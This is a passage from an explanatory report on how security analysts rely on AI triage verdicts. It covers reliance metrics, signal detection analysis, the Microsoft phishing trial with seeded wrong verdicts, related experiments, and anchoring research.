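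*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between the groups by the share of unaided people who disagreed with the machine, since only those people could have switched to its answer. In the invented example, 75 per cent of unaided analysts escalated the alert and the difference between the groups was 20 percentage points, so the label changed the minds of about 27 per cent (20 ÷ 75) of those who would otherwise have escalated it. This assumes that the two groups are alike and that nobody reacts against the label.

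This measure doesn't require analysts to record a first answer, so they can work as usual. But anchoring, deliberate deference and ending the search early can all cause excess errors. Excess errors also don't show that following the label was unreasonable, because that depends on what other evidence the analyst could have found.

### Reporting both kinds of error

A low rate of over-reliance proves little by itself, because an analyst who rejects every verdict never over-relies on the machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Some experiments also reported how often people agreed with the machine or switched to its answer, but these rates don't account for whether the machine was right.

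The simplest definitions use only the verdict and the final decision:

over-reliance = wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts

under-reliance = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts

With these definitions, an analyst who would have closed the alert anyway still counts as over-relying on a wrong "benign" verdict. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter pair of measures that requires a first answer:

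relative AI reliance = switches to a right verdict ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the verdict right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the verdict wrong

An analyst who accepts every verdict scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and 0 per cent on relative self-reliance, and one who rejects every verdict scores the reverse. The dermatologists who used CORA scored about 64 per cent on both.

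Berger and colleagues calculated both kinds of rate from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

The first situation arose in about 21 per cent of cases and the second in about 13 per cent. In 1,000 cases, people would therefore have rejected about 139 useful corrections and accepted about 26 harmful ones. A researcher who reported only the 20 per cent over-reliance might recommend more scepticism, which could lead people to reject even more useful corrections. In a SOC, which problem is worse would also depend on how many of those 26 were missed attacks.

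*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first answer already agrees with the machine's advice. The stricter measures therefore leave out most cases. They exclude cases where an analyst and an agent both overlook the same attack, however damaging the mistake. Asking for a first answer also changes how the analyst works, and is one remedy a SOC might want to test.

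Most of this evidence comes from people outside the relevant profession. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers.

### Seeing the difference, or changing the threshold

An analyst who misses more attacks after getting a triage agent may have become worse at recognising them, or may now require stronger evidence before escalating. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It treats the evidence in each alert as a point on a scale. Attacks tend to score higher than harmless alerts, but the two overlap, and the analyst escalates any alert above some threshold.

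The calculation uses the hit rate, which is the share of attacks the analyst escalates, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless alerts the analyst escalates. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so z(50 per cent) is 0 and z(80 per cent) is about 0.84. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

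d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between attacks and harmless alerts on the analyst's scale. An analyst who is guessing has a d' of 0. The decision threshold, c, is positive when the analyst is reluctant to call an alert an attack and negative when the analyst does so readily.

In the invented figures below, 10 per cent of alerts are attacks, and a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless escalation.

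| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Loss per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 380 |
| Agent makes the analyst more reluctant | 60% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 | 468 |
| Agent makes the analyst less discerning | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 580 |

With the agent, the analyst misses 40 per cent of attacks in both cases, but for different reasons. In the middle row, the analyst can tell attacks from harmless alerts as well as before, so a reminder of the harm missed attacks can do might be enough. In the bottom row, the analyst has become worse at telling them apart and needs better evidence or a better way to examine it.

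This distinction matters when testing a requirement to consider alternatives. If the requirement only makes analysts nervous, they will escalate more of everything and catch more seeded attacks. In a trial with only attacks, this would look like success. To test whether analysts have become better at telling attacks from harmless alerts, the trial must also include harmless alerts and count how many the analysts escalate.

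The best threshold depends on the base rate and the costs:

best c = ln(harmless alerts per attack ÷ relative cost of a missed attack) ÷ d'

With 9 harmless alerts per attack, a cost ratio of 10 and a d' of 1.68, the best c is −0.06, so the analyst's original threshold was nearly ideal. If only 1 per cent of alerts are attacks, the best c rises to 1.36. Whether an analyst is too reluctant to call an alert an attack can therefore depend on how common attacks are in that SOC.

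A high d' doesn't prove that the analyst examined anything, because an analyst who copies every verdict from an accurate agent will have the same d' as the agent. Researchers therefore need to look separately at cases where the agent's verdict was wrong.

Berger and colleagues apply the same formulas to advice. They count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, using only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. The average hit rate of 34 per cent and false-alarm rate of 20 per cent give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, which means people could barely tell right advice from wrong and were reluctant to accept either.

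The formulas assume that the evidence for attacks and for harmless alerts is equally spread out, which may not be true of security alerts. They also fail when an analyst catches every attack or none, because z is then infinite. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses in such cases, adds half a hit to the count and one case to the total. An analyst who catches four attacks out of four then has a hit rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90 per cent, and one who catches three has a rate of 70 per cent. Because a single alert changes the rate by 20 percentage points, tests this small can be used to compare groups but not to grade individuals.

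### Does faster reading mean premature closure?

A person who makes a wrong decision after seeing a misleading clue may have examined everything and still been persuaded, so the error alone doesn't establish premature closure. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe closure more directly by measuring how long people spent reading.

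In one study, 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases, each based on a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis. Each case had three versions, one with no misleading finding, one with a misleading finding at the beginning, and one with it at the end. Each student saw four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice.

In one case, a lawyer with abdominal pain had liver cirrhosis, and the misleading finding was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The students read the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens, moving on when they were ready, and then gave the most likely diagnosis. The researchers divided the time spent on each screen by its number of words. They gave one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

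| Misleading finding | Accuracy | Errors matching the misleading finding | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

Misleading findings reduced accuracy wherever they appeared, and students made more than twice as many errors of the kind each finding suggested. Students read about 11 per cent faster when the misleading finding came early than when there was none. When it came late, reading time did not differ significantly from cases with none. Al Essa and colleagues had considered that competing explanations might slow students' reading, but this didn't happen.

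The difference in accuracy between early and late findings was not statistically significant. This matters because the order of the evidence was the only point where Norman conceded a possible bias.

The reading times are consistent with premature closure, since a student who thinks "prostate cancer" after the first few lines may skim the rest. Reading time fell most on the physical examination screen, from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds per word. In the lawyer's case, the misleading finding was in the history, so its wording can't explain the faster reading on the physical examination screen.

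But less reading time doesn't prove that students stopped considering other explanations. They all went through every screen, so the study measured faster reading rather than an abandoned search. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if students kept reading mainly to verify their first idea. A plausible explanation might also make the remaining text easier to follow, and an expert who correctly recognises a condition at once would read quickly too.

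The published analysis also compares average times and accuracy across the three versions, but doesn't test whether the cases students read fastest were the ones they got wrong. Accuracy was only 0.27 even without a misleading finding, so many students probably lacked the knowledge to reach the right answer however long they read.

Some of the apparent closure could also be students following instructions. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and told them that "the first impression is often correct". Students in all three conditions saw these instructions, so the instructions alone can't have produced the difference in reading time. But they gave students a reason to stop thinking once they had a first impression, and a misleading finding at the beginning supplied that impression early. Al Essa and colleagues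 accept that the instruction may have amplified the effect and call for tests with less time pressure.

SOC analysts also work quickly, but a SOC is unlikely to tell them that first impressions are often correct. The study is therefore a good reason to look for premature closure in triage, but its 11 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much premature closure to expect there.

### Recording the search

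A SOC can measure search more directly than by timing it, because analysts open evidence and run queries in software that keeps a log. Before a trial, experts who know the right answer can identify the decisive evidence in each case. The rate of early stopping is then:

early stopping = cases concluded without opening the decisive evidence ÷ all cases concluded

The decisive evidence on the REVERSE ticket was the web request. If analysts decide 40 similar tickets and never open the request on 14 of them, the rate of decisions made without the decisive evidence is 35 per cent. The measure counts all 14 even if the agent's verdict was right on 11, so it can detect a risky habit before it causes a missed attack.

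Analysts can open a log without reading it, and the agent's report may already quote the decisive line. Analysts with a good agent should also open fewer items, because repeating its lookups adds little. A fall in the total number of items opened is therefore weak evidence of premature closure. Researchers should check whether analysts open the evidence that could overturn the verdict.

The number of queries has a similar weakness. Ten searches for the outside address's bad reputation are less useful than one look at the request. Researchers can instead count the queries whose results could change the decision, but they need to classify them without knowing which analysts were under the requirement.

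The number of alternative explanations recorded in tickets is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to fake, since requiring analysts to name an alternative will increase the count even if they don't investigate it. A more useful measure is how often an analyst names an alternative and then, before closing the ticket, opens evidence that could distinguish it from the verdict.

A trial can also test whether stopping early caused an error. After an analyst records a wrong answer without opening the decisive evidence, the researcher can show the analyst that evidence and ask again. If the analyst then answers correctly, stopping early probably caused the error. If the analyst keeps the wrong answer, a longer search would not have helped.

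### How many analysts and how many seeded errors?

Suppose a SOC wants to know whether requiring analysts to consider alternatives reduces the share of seeded errors they miss from 45 to 30 per cent. In the earlier invented example, analysts without a label would have been wrong 25 per cent of the time, so this ambitious target would mean removing three-quarters of the harm done by the label.

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if there is none. For two proportions, the approximate number of observations in each group is:

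n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to those two chances, and Al Essa and colleagues used it to plan their study. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.30, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 observations per group.

If each analyst saw one seeded error, the SOC would need 160 analysts per group. Showing each analyst four errors reduces this, but not to 40, because an analyst who catches one error is more likely to catch the others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of seeded errors per analyst and r is the correlation between results from the same analyst. With four errors and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. The trial then needs 256 observations per group, which requires 64 analysts per group and 128 in all.

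Few SOCs employ that many analysts, so the trial would probably have to combine several organisations. If the true effect were half as large (a fall from 45 to 37.5 per cent), each group would need about 269 analysts. A small trial that finds no benefit is therefore weak evidence that no benefit exists.

Seeding more errors per analyst reduces the number of analysts needed, but each added error helps less. Eight errors reduce the requirement from 64 analysts per group to 48, and twenty reduce it only to 39.

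Seeded errors also change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. Suppose the agent is normally right 95 per cent of the time. If an analyst sees 20 alerts and four have seeded errors, the agent is right at most 80 per cent of the time during the test. An analyst who notices will reasonably trust it less, and the trial would then underestimate over-reliance in ordinary work.

To keep the agent's accuracy at 95 per cent, four wrong verdicts must be mixed with 76 correct ones. At five minutes per alert, each analyst would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to review all 80. Twenty wrong verdicts would require 400 alerts, or more than 33 hours per analyst.

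If the seeded errors are attacks with a "benign" label, they also raise the base rate of attacks. Suppose attacks normally make up 1 per cent of alerts, and the trial includes four among 80 alerts, or 5 per cent. With a d' of 1.68, and missed attacks counted as ten times as bad as needless escalations, the best c falls from 1.36 to 0.38. An analyst who adjusted fully to each base rate would catch about 68 per cent of attacks in the trial but only 30 per cent in ordinary work, even though their ability to recognise attacks was the same in both.

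Real analysts might adjust less, or not at all if they don't notice the change. But they may also recognise seeded cases by some artificial detail, or hear about them from colleagues, and start looking for the next one. A trial can reduce these problems by spreading a few realistic cases over several weeks and giving both groups the same mix. Both groups will then be equally suspicious of the agent, so the comparison is fair. They may still miss a smaller share of attacks than they would on an ordinary day.

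## What happens when security analysts see a machine's verdict?

The Microsoft trial by Bono appears to be the only randomised trial that gave security analysts deliberately wrong verdicts and included a group that saw no verdicts. Its most important result is that analysts who saw verdicts missed 46 per cent of the phishing emails that the agent wrongly called benign, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without verdicts. Whether the first group relied on the agent too much depends on how the verdicts affected their decisions on the other emails, which were far more numerous.

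### The Microsoft phishing trial

The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, and about three-quarters had at least a year's experience. Each triaged 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders had judged 11 of the 93 malicious and the rest harmless. For each email, the analyst could open a folder with a screenshot, the message's source text, its links and pictures of the linked pages. The analyst then chose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back.

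A control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. A verdict group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts on the main screen and could open a short rationale in the folder. Their queue began with the five emails the agent had labeled malicious. Another 59 analysts got a queue in the same order but saw no verdicts and didn't know an agent had sorted it.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study. To make a false "benign" verdict, he took a real phishing email and attached the rationale from a similar harmless one. A phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He created ten false "benign" verdicts and five false "malicious" ones. Every queue contained one email with each kind of false verdict, along with four phishing emails and 19 harmless ones with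 correct verdicts.

The verdict group read that "malicious" verdicts were about 80 per cent correct and "benign" verdicts about 95 per cent correct. Both figures were true of the queue (4 out of 5 and 19 out of 20), so this experiment avoids Collins's objection to Rastogi's experiments, that the researchers had misled people about the machine's accuracy.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Verdict group | Control group | Difference |
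|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, rightly "malicious" | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Harmless, rightly "benign" | Benign | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Harmless, wrongly "malicious" | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| Phishing, wrongly "benign" | Benign | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The bottom row corresponds to about 26 of 56 analysts in the verdict group and 9 of 52 in the control group. With groups this size, the 29-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the effect is real but could be anywhere from modest to very large.

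The verdicts also prevented many mistakes. The control group called 35 per cent of the correctly labelled harmless emails malicious, compared with 14 per cent in the verdict group. By Berger's method, which makes the two effects comparable, analysts gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Correct "benign" verdicts changed the answers of about 60 per cent of the analysts who would otherwise have raised a false alarm (21 ÷ 35), while wrong ones changed the answers of about 35 per cent of those who would otherwise have caught the attack (29 ÷ 83).

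Some of the 29 points may come from the order of the queue. In the verdict group, the wrongly labelled phishing email always came after the first five, in a long run of harmless messages. In the control group, it could come anywhere. An analyst who has just dismissed a dozen harmless emails may dismiss the next one more quickly, with or without a verdict. Results from the group with the sorted queue and no verdicts could settle this, but the published accuracy table omits them.

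The seeded errors may also differ from the agent's real ones. The agent had originally recognised these phishing emails, so they were probably easier than the attacks it misses, and the control group caught 83 per cent of them. Analysts without verdicts would miss more of the harder emails, so a wrong verdict might do less damage there. But a genuine mistake comes with a rationale written for that email, which could be more persuasive than a borrowed one.

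### Did the analysts rubber-stamp?

Bono states in the abstract that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts. In the discussion, Bono extends this claim to verdicts in general, which the results for "benign" verdicts support less easily.

Even the narrower claim has weak support. The verdict group accepted wrong "malicious" verdicts 54 per cent of the time, and the control group called the same kind of email malicious 48 per cent of the time. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the 6-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 19 points. The true effect could be anywhere from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise. A 25-point rise would be almost as large as the effect of wrong "benign" verdicts.

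The trial also does not firmly establish that analysts treat the two kinds of verdict differently. Wrong "benign" verdicts raised errors by 23 points more than wrong "malicious" ones, but the margin of error on that difference is about 25 points, assuming the two effects are independent.

The other evidence against rubber-stamping is Bono's finding that the verdict group spent 53 per cent longer on malicious emails. The table gives the times as 2.8 and 1.9 seconds per email, which can't be right because that is too short to investigate a phishing email. The numbers make sense as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 that the table gives for the "full corpus", which must mean the whole queue.

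Even with the units corrected, the extra time is hard to interpret. Four of the five phishing emails came at the start of the verdict group's queue, when analysts were still getting used to the task and probably worked more slowly. The control group met them at random points. Times for the analysts who had the sorted queue without verdicts would show how much the order matters, but they are missing from this table too. The trial report also includes no record of which files analysts opened, so we can't distinguish premature closure from a full reading that ended in the wrong answer.

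Better evidence that most analysts were not simply copying is that more than half rejected the wrong "benign" verdict, even though the payment rule made copying attractive. Analysts earned four points for each phishing email they identified and one for each harmless email. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed, and paid from $85 for the top tenth down to $35 for anyone below the top 30 per cent who had worked in good faith. An analyst who copied all 25 verdicts would have scored 35 points out of 40 in a fraction of the time the others took. The percentages in the table imply average scores of about 33 for the verdict group and 29 for the control group.

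### Mostly a change of threshold

Sensitivity (d') and the decision threshold (c) help explain the misses. The table below covers only the emails that the agent labelled benign. The paper does not report d' or c. The values here are approximate because they are calculated from its pooled percentages using the standard formulas.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
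| Verdict group | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

The verdict mainly changed how readily analysts called an email malicious. Analysts in the control group did so rather readily, and a "benign" verdict made analysts reluctant. It seems to have made them only slightly worse at telling malicious emails from benign ones, but the loss could be substantial, because the uncertainty in the hit rates alone gives the difference in d', which measures this ability, a margin of about 0.5 either way.

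Some of the shift was justified. Attacks made up one in five emails in the whole queue but only one in 20 of those labelled benign, so an analyst should want more evidence before contradicting that label. Under the payment rule, which made a miss cost four times as much as a false alarm, the best c was 0 without verdicts and about 1.3 with a "benign" verdict. The analysts' c moved only from −0.28 to 0.49, so by that rule they gave the verdict too little weight.

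If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, however, the best c with a "benign" verdict is about 0.54, very close to where the analysts set it. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use the same ratio in a computer simulation of SOC triage. They assumed the ratio rather than measuring the harm of a missed attack, and they note that studies of how such displays affect analysts' decisions are scarce.

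Each queue had 19 correct "benign" verdicts and one wrong one. By the rates in the table, seeing these verdicts prevented an average of about 4.0 false alarms per analyst (19 × 0.21) and added 0.29 missed attacks. Showing the verdicts therefore does more harm than good only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm (4.0 ÷ 0.29).

For a single phishing email, 14 could be too high or too low. Many stolen passwords do no harm, but one that leads to a ransomware attack would cost far more than 14 wasted investigations. The break-even point also rises as the agent improves. If "benign" verdicts were right 99 times in 100 and analysts responded to them in the same way, the break-even point would be about 72.

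If requiring analysts to consider other explanations only made them more suspicious, it would reverse the shift and bring back many of the false alarms. The trial doesn't show whether such a requirement would do more than that, because no group had to name another explanation.

### Letting the agent close "benign" emails

Bono draws a different lesson from the same results. He argues that there is little point in asking analysts to review "benign" verdicts, since they usually agree with them. In his view, the agent should close those emails itself and leave analysts the ones it flags as malicious. Microsoft's product already works this way, and Bono calls the protocol "resolve-benign". He works for Microsoft, so he is assessing his employer's design.

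Nobody in the trial worked under this protocol. Bono estimated its effect by combining analysts' answers on the "malicious" emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. The figures below apply the same method to 1,000 emails with the trial's mix, including 200 attacks, 40 of which the agent labels benign. Like d' and c, they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Arrangement | Emails analysts read | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
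|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 164 | 36 | 285 |
| Verdicts shown, analysts read everything | 1,000 | 162 | 38 | 128 |
| Agent closes "benign" emails | 200 | 141 | 59 | 22 |

When analysts see the agent's verdicts but still read every email, they catch about as many attacks as they would without the agent and raise fewer than half as many false alarms. This is because the verdicts help them confirm real attacks as well as dismiss harmless emails.

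Automatic closure saves four-fifths of the reading but misses 21 more attacks than that arrangement does. Analysts who were wrongly told that an attack was benign still caught it 54 per cent of the time, whereas automatic closure would miss every such attack. Analysts would need 24 hours to read the 800 "benign" emails at 1.8 minutes each. They would find about 22 attacks, or roughly one every 67 minutes, and raise five false alarms. If only 12 per cent of emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's original sample, each attack would take about two hours to find. Some organisations would consider that a good use of an analyst's time, but others don't have the time to spare. Bono calls the protocol optimal, but that depends on what a missed attack costs, which the paper doesn't estimate.

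The evidence that automatic closure does no harm is also weaker than Bono suggests. One research question was whether the share of attacks caught would stay within 3 percentage points of the manual figure. When the agent is assumed to catch 80 per cent of attacks, the share falls by an estimated 4 points after adjustment for experience, and the unadjusted average falls from 79 to 70 per cent. Bono reports that the change was not statistically significant and concludes that the productivity gains come with no loss of protection. But the adjusted estimate has a margin of roughly 12 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a large fall.

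The headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. The agent caught all 11 attacks in the original sample, but an agent that catches 80 per cent of attacks would do the same about 9 per cent of the time. Bono writes that 80 per cent is close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples. At that rate, analysts with the agent find 5.0 times as many attacks per minute, or 3.1 times as many if a fifth of the emails are malicious. This measure also doesn't account for attacks that nobody finds.

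Those undetected misses are the main problem with the proposal, because they make the agent look more accurate than it is. Reviewers who recheck a sample of closed emails should not see the agent's verdict. If reviewers behaved like the analysts in the trial, those who saw the verdict would find 22 of the 40 attacks among the 800 closed emails, and those who did not would find about 33. The second group would also flag about 266 harmless emails, so someone would have to check their findings.

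*Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports a survey of 720 analysts, who favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling of tasks and had little wish for anything in between. Reading every email with a verdict attached is one of the arrangements in between. Analysts may be happy to hand over the whole job, but their preferences don't show which arrangement catches more attacks.

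### Other experiments in SOCs

Concern about over-reliance in SOCs predates this evidence. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews 48 of the 599 articles found in a search of four databases. Under its resulting guidelines, SOC tools should justify their recommendations, disclose how reliable they have been, and show the options they rejected as well as those they propose. These options are ways to contain an attack and restore systems, not other explanations of an alert.

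The guidelines came from themes in the literature rather than from tests on analysts. The Microsoft trial has since applied one of them by telling analysts how reliable each kind of verdict was. The analysts still missed nearly half of the attacks that had been wrongly labeled "benign". Disclosure may have reduced the misses, but the trial can't show whether it did, because every analyst who saw verdicts also saw the reliability figures.

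Analysts also judge a tool's reliability from their experience with it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants triage a sequence of simulated alerts using an AI tool that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. They report that participants who saw errors early stayed sceptical and kept overriding the tool after it improved, while those who saw early successes gradually came to accept nearly all its recommendations. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than hedged ones.

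If this is right, an agent's first week in a SOC could matter more than its long-run accuracy. But according to the paper, every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, and the tool behaved the same way for all of them, so nobody met more early errors than anyone else. The sceptics may be the people who noticed the errors, or who distrusted the tool from the start. The paper gives no sample size or statistical tests, and some of the participants were not SOC analysts. It describes two ways people behave but does not establish the cause.

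The form of the explanation may matter too. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. One kind was a counterfactual, which described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.

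Accuracy was 65 per cent with a confidence display, 71 with a short written rationale, 78 with a counterfactual and 82 with a hybrid that showed the confidence level first and more detail on request. Participants took longest with counterfactuals, at 21.2 seconds per alert compared with 16.7 for the written rationale, and found them the most demanding. The results table has no column headings, but the columns can be matched to the explanation types using the text's descriptions of which was fastest, which was most tiring and which led to the most changes of mind.

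A counterfactual is similar to an alternative explanation, but not the same. On the REVERSE ticket, a counterfactual might show the analyst that the agent would have chosen "benign" if VirusTotal had reported no detections. That usefully exposes a weak basis for the verdict, but it doesn't raise the possibility of an image with an unlucky filename.

Rajhans did not include a group without AI or report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the counterfactuals could have helped people catch the AI's mistakes or persuaded them to accept more of its correct answers. Participants changed their first judgement in 12 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the explanation. Rajhans calls the highest rate "justified" without showing how many of the changes were improvements. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks and describes the findings as preliminary because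 the sample was small.

Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* reports on a larger benchmark by another vendor, Dropzone, in which 148 security professionals investigated alerts manually or with AI assistance. Those with assistance were faster and more accurate. This average gain is compatible with the Microsoft results, in which verdicts improved most answers but made answers about one type of email much worse.

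Analysts also vary widely when they see no verdict. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), four analysts from one SOC sorted alerts without being told that a model had selected some of the queues. On the same unranked queue, one analyst escalated 62 per cent of alerts, another 24 per cent and a third 17 per cent, and their agreement was no better than chance.

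The speed of the work may explain much of this. The four analysts made 13,798 valid decisions. If each worked two sessions of about 45 minutes, as the design describes, they averaged about 1.6 seconds per alert, which is enough time to react to a title and a severity rating but not to investigate. Still, differences between analysts could easily be as large as the effect of a verdict, so a trial comparing a few analysts who see verdicts with a few who don't would provide very little evidence about that effect.

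### Vulnerability reports and code review

Security staff also have to decide which software flaws to fix first, and an experiment on this task found resistance to AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 computer science master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report described a flaw and what was known about attackers' use of it, with a recommendation to rate the likelihood of exploitation as medium or high. The researchers attributed half the recommendations to a human analyst with over 15 years' experience and half to HackHunter, "an established ML algorithm with high accuracy scores". They also reversed half the recommendations to contradict the centre's own rating.

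The odds of a student disagreeing with a recommendation were about 1.9 times as high when it was labeled as the AI's. They were about 1.4 times as high when the recommendation was wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant. Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing, and there was no sign that they were better at spotting wrong recommendations. The label seems to have affected the students at least as much as the quality of the advice did.

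The effect of the label may simply reflect students' reluctance to choose "high". In the published plan for the first group of students, the human always recommended "medium" and the AI always recommended "high", whether the true rating was medium or high. Students who thought "high" was alarmist would therefore have appeared to distrust AI. The notes to the plan also define the opposite combinations, and if the second group of students saw those, the problem would largely cancel out.

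The experiment can't measure anchoring on either source because no group rated the reports unaided. But it does show why the Microsoft result should not be taken to mean that people in security generally defer to machines. Van Gerwen and colleagues call their study preliminary and ask for a repeat with professionals.

There is clearer evidence that programmers anchor on a machine's number when they judge code. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), Wyrich and colleagues asked people to read three pieces of code and rate how easy they were to understand. Beside the code, one group saw a score of 4 and the other a score of 8, supposedly from a validated metric that the researchers had in fact made up. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports that the groups' average ratings differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. The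 experiment shows that the score influenced the ratings, but not that anyone made an avoidable mistake, because the participants had reason to think the score was informative and a subjective rating has no right answer.

Code review resembles triage more closely, because a reviewer can miss a real fault. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers looked for faults that the researchers had planted in code, and some started from an AI-written review. Those developers found barely any planted faults beyond the ones the review listed, and no more in total than developers who worked without one. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews also drew attention to a larger number of minor problems, but they did not help developers find more of the serious ones and saved no time.

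This looks more like premature closure than anything in the Microsoft trial does. Reviewers found little outside the AI's list, even though nothing in it indicated that the rest of the code was sound. An analyst who receives a triage report with three suspicious findings could likewise stop at three, even if all three are correct. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests that companies could withhold the automated review until the reviewer has submitted their own comments.

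## Does thinking of alternatives reduce anchoring in laboratory experiments?

Psychologists were testing ways to make people consider alternatives decades before triage agents existed. Giving reasons against an answer often weakened its influence, but many of the groups were small. People who had to produce a long list of alternatives sometimes became more convinced of the original answer. None of the experiments used a machine's verdict, and the anchors were usually poor evidence or none. The experiments are therefore more useful for deciding what a requirement should ask of an analyst than for predicting how well it would work in a SOC.

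### Two accounts of anchoring

According to the adjustment account, people start from the anchor and move away from it, but stop too soon, at the first value that seems acceptable. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a task in which students quickly estimated a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 guessed about 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order guessed even lower. The answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise the result enough.

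Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued in 2001 that people treat an anchor differently when they have thought of it themselves. An American who doesn't know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, realise this is too early, and move forward a few years. Adjustment describes this process well, but it is a less convincing account of what people do when an experimenter supplies the number.

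Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that an anchor makes people retrieve facts that fit it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) gives the example of someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. The person tests the possibility that it costs 40,000, and so thinks of expensive cars such as Mercedes and BMWs. These cars are still on the person's mind when they make their own estimate, which is therefore too high. Similarly, an analyst who reads "malicious" might remember earlier attacks that looked like the current case and not think of the harmless crawlers that did too.

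The accounts make different predictions about requiring people to consider alternatives. If people stop adjusting too soon, anything that keeps them working on the problem should help, including more time or a reward for accuracy. If they retrieve one-sided facts, more effort could produce more of them, and only a task that brings contrary facts to mind should help.

Some evidence supports the retrieval account. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson and others in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the anchor reduced the anchor's effect. But in Rastogi's first experiment, people rejected wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. That fits the adjustment account, although the extra time may also have let people find more facts against the predictions.

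Analysts receive a machine verdict rather than generate it themselves, so under Epley and Gilovich's distinction, the retrieval account should describe its effect better than the adjustment account does. An analyst's own first hunch is closer to the anchors that people adjust from.

### Arguing against a price

Mussweiler and colleagues tested whether contrary facts weaken an anchor by sending an experimenter to garages and car dealers with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett. He posed as a customer and asked 60 men with more than five years in the trade whether a small dent was still worth repairing. He told half of them he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks and told the other half 5,000. He then asked each man whether that price was too high or too low.

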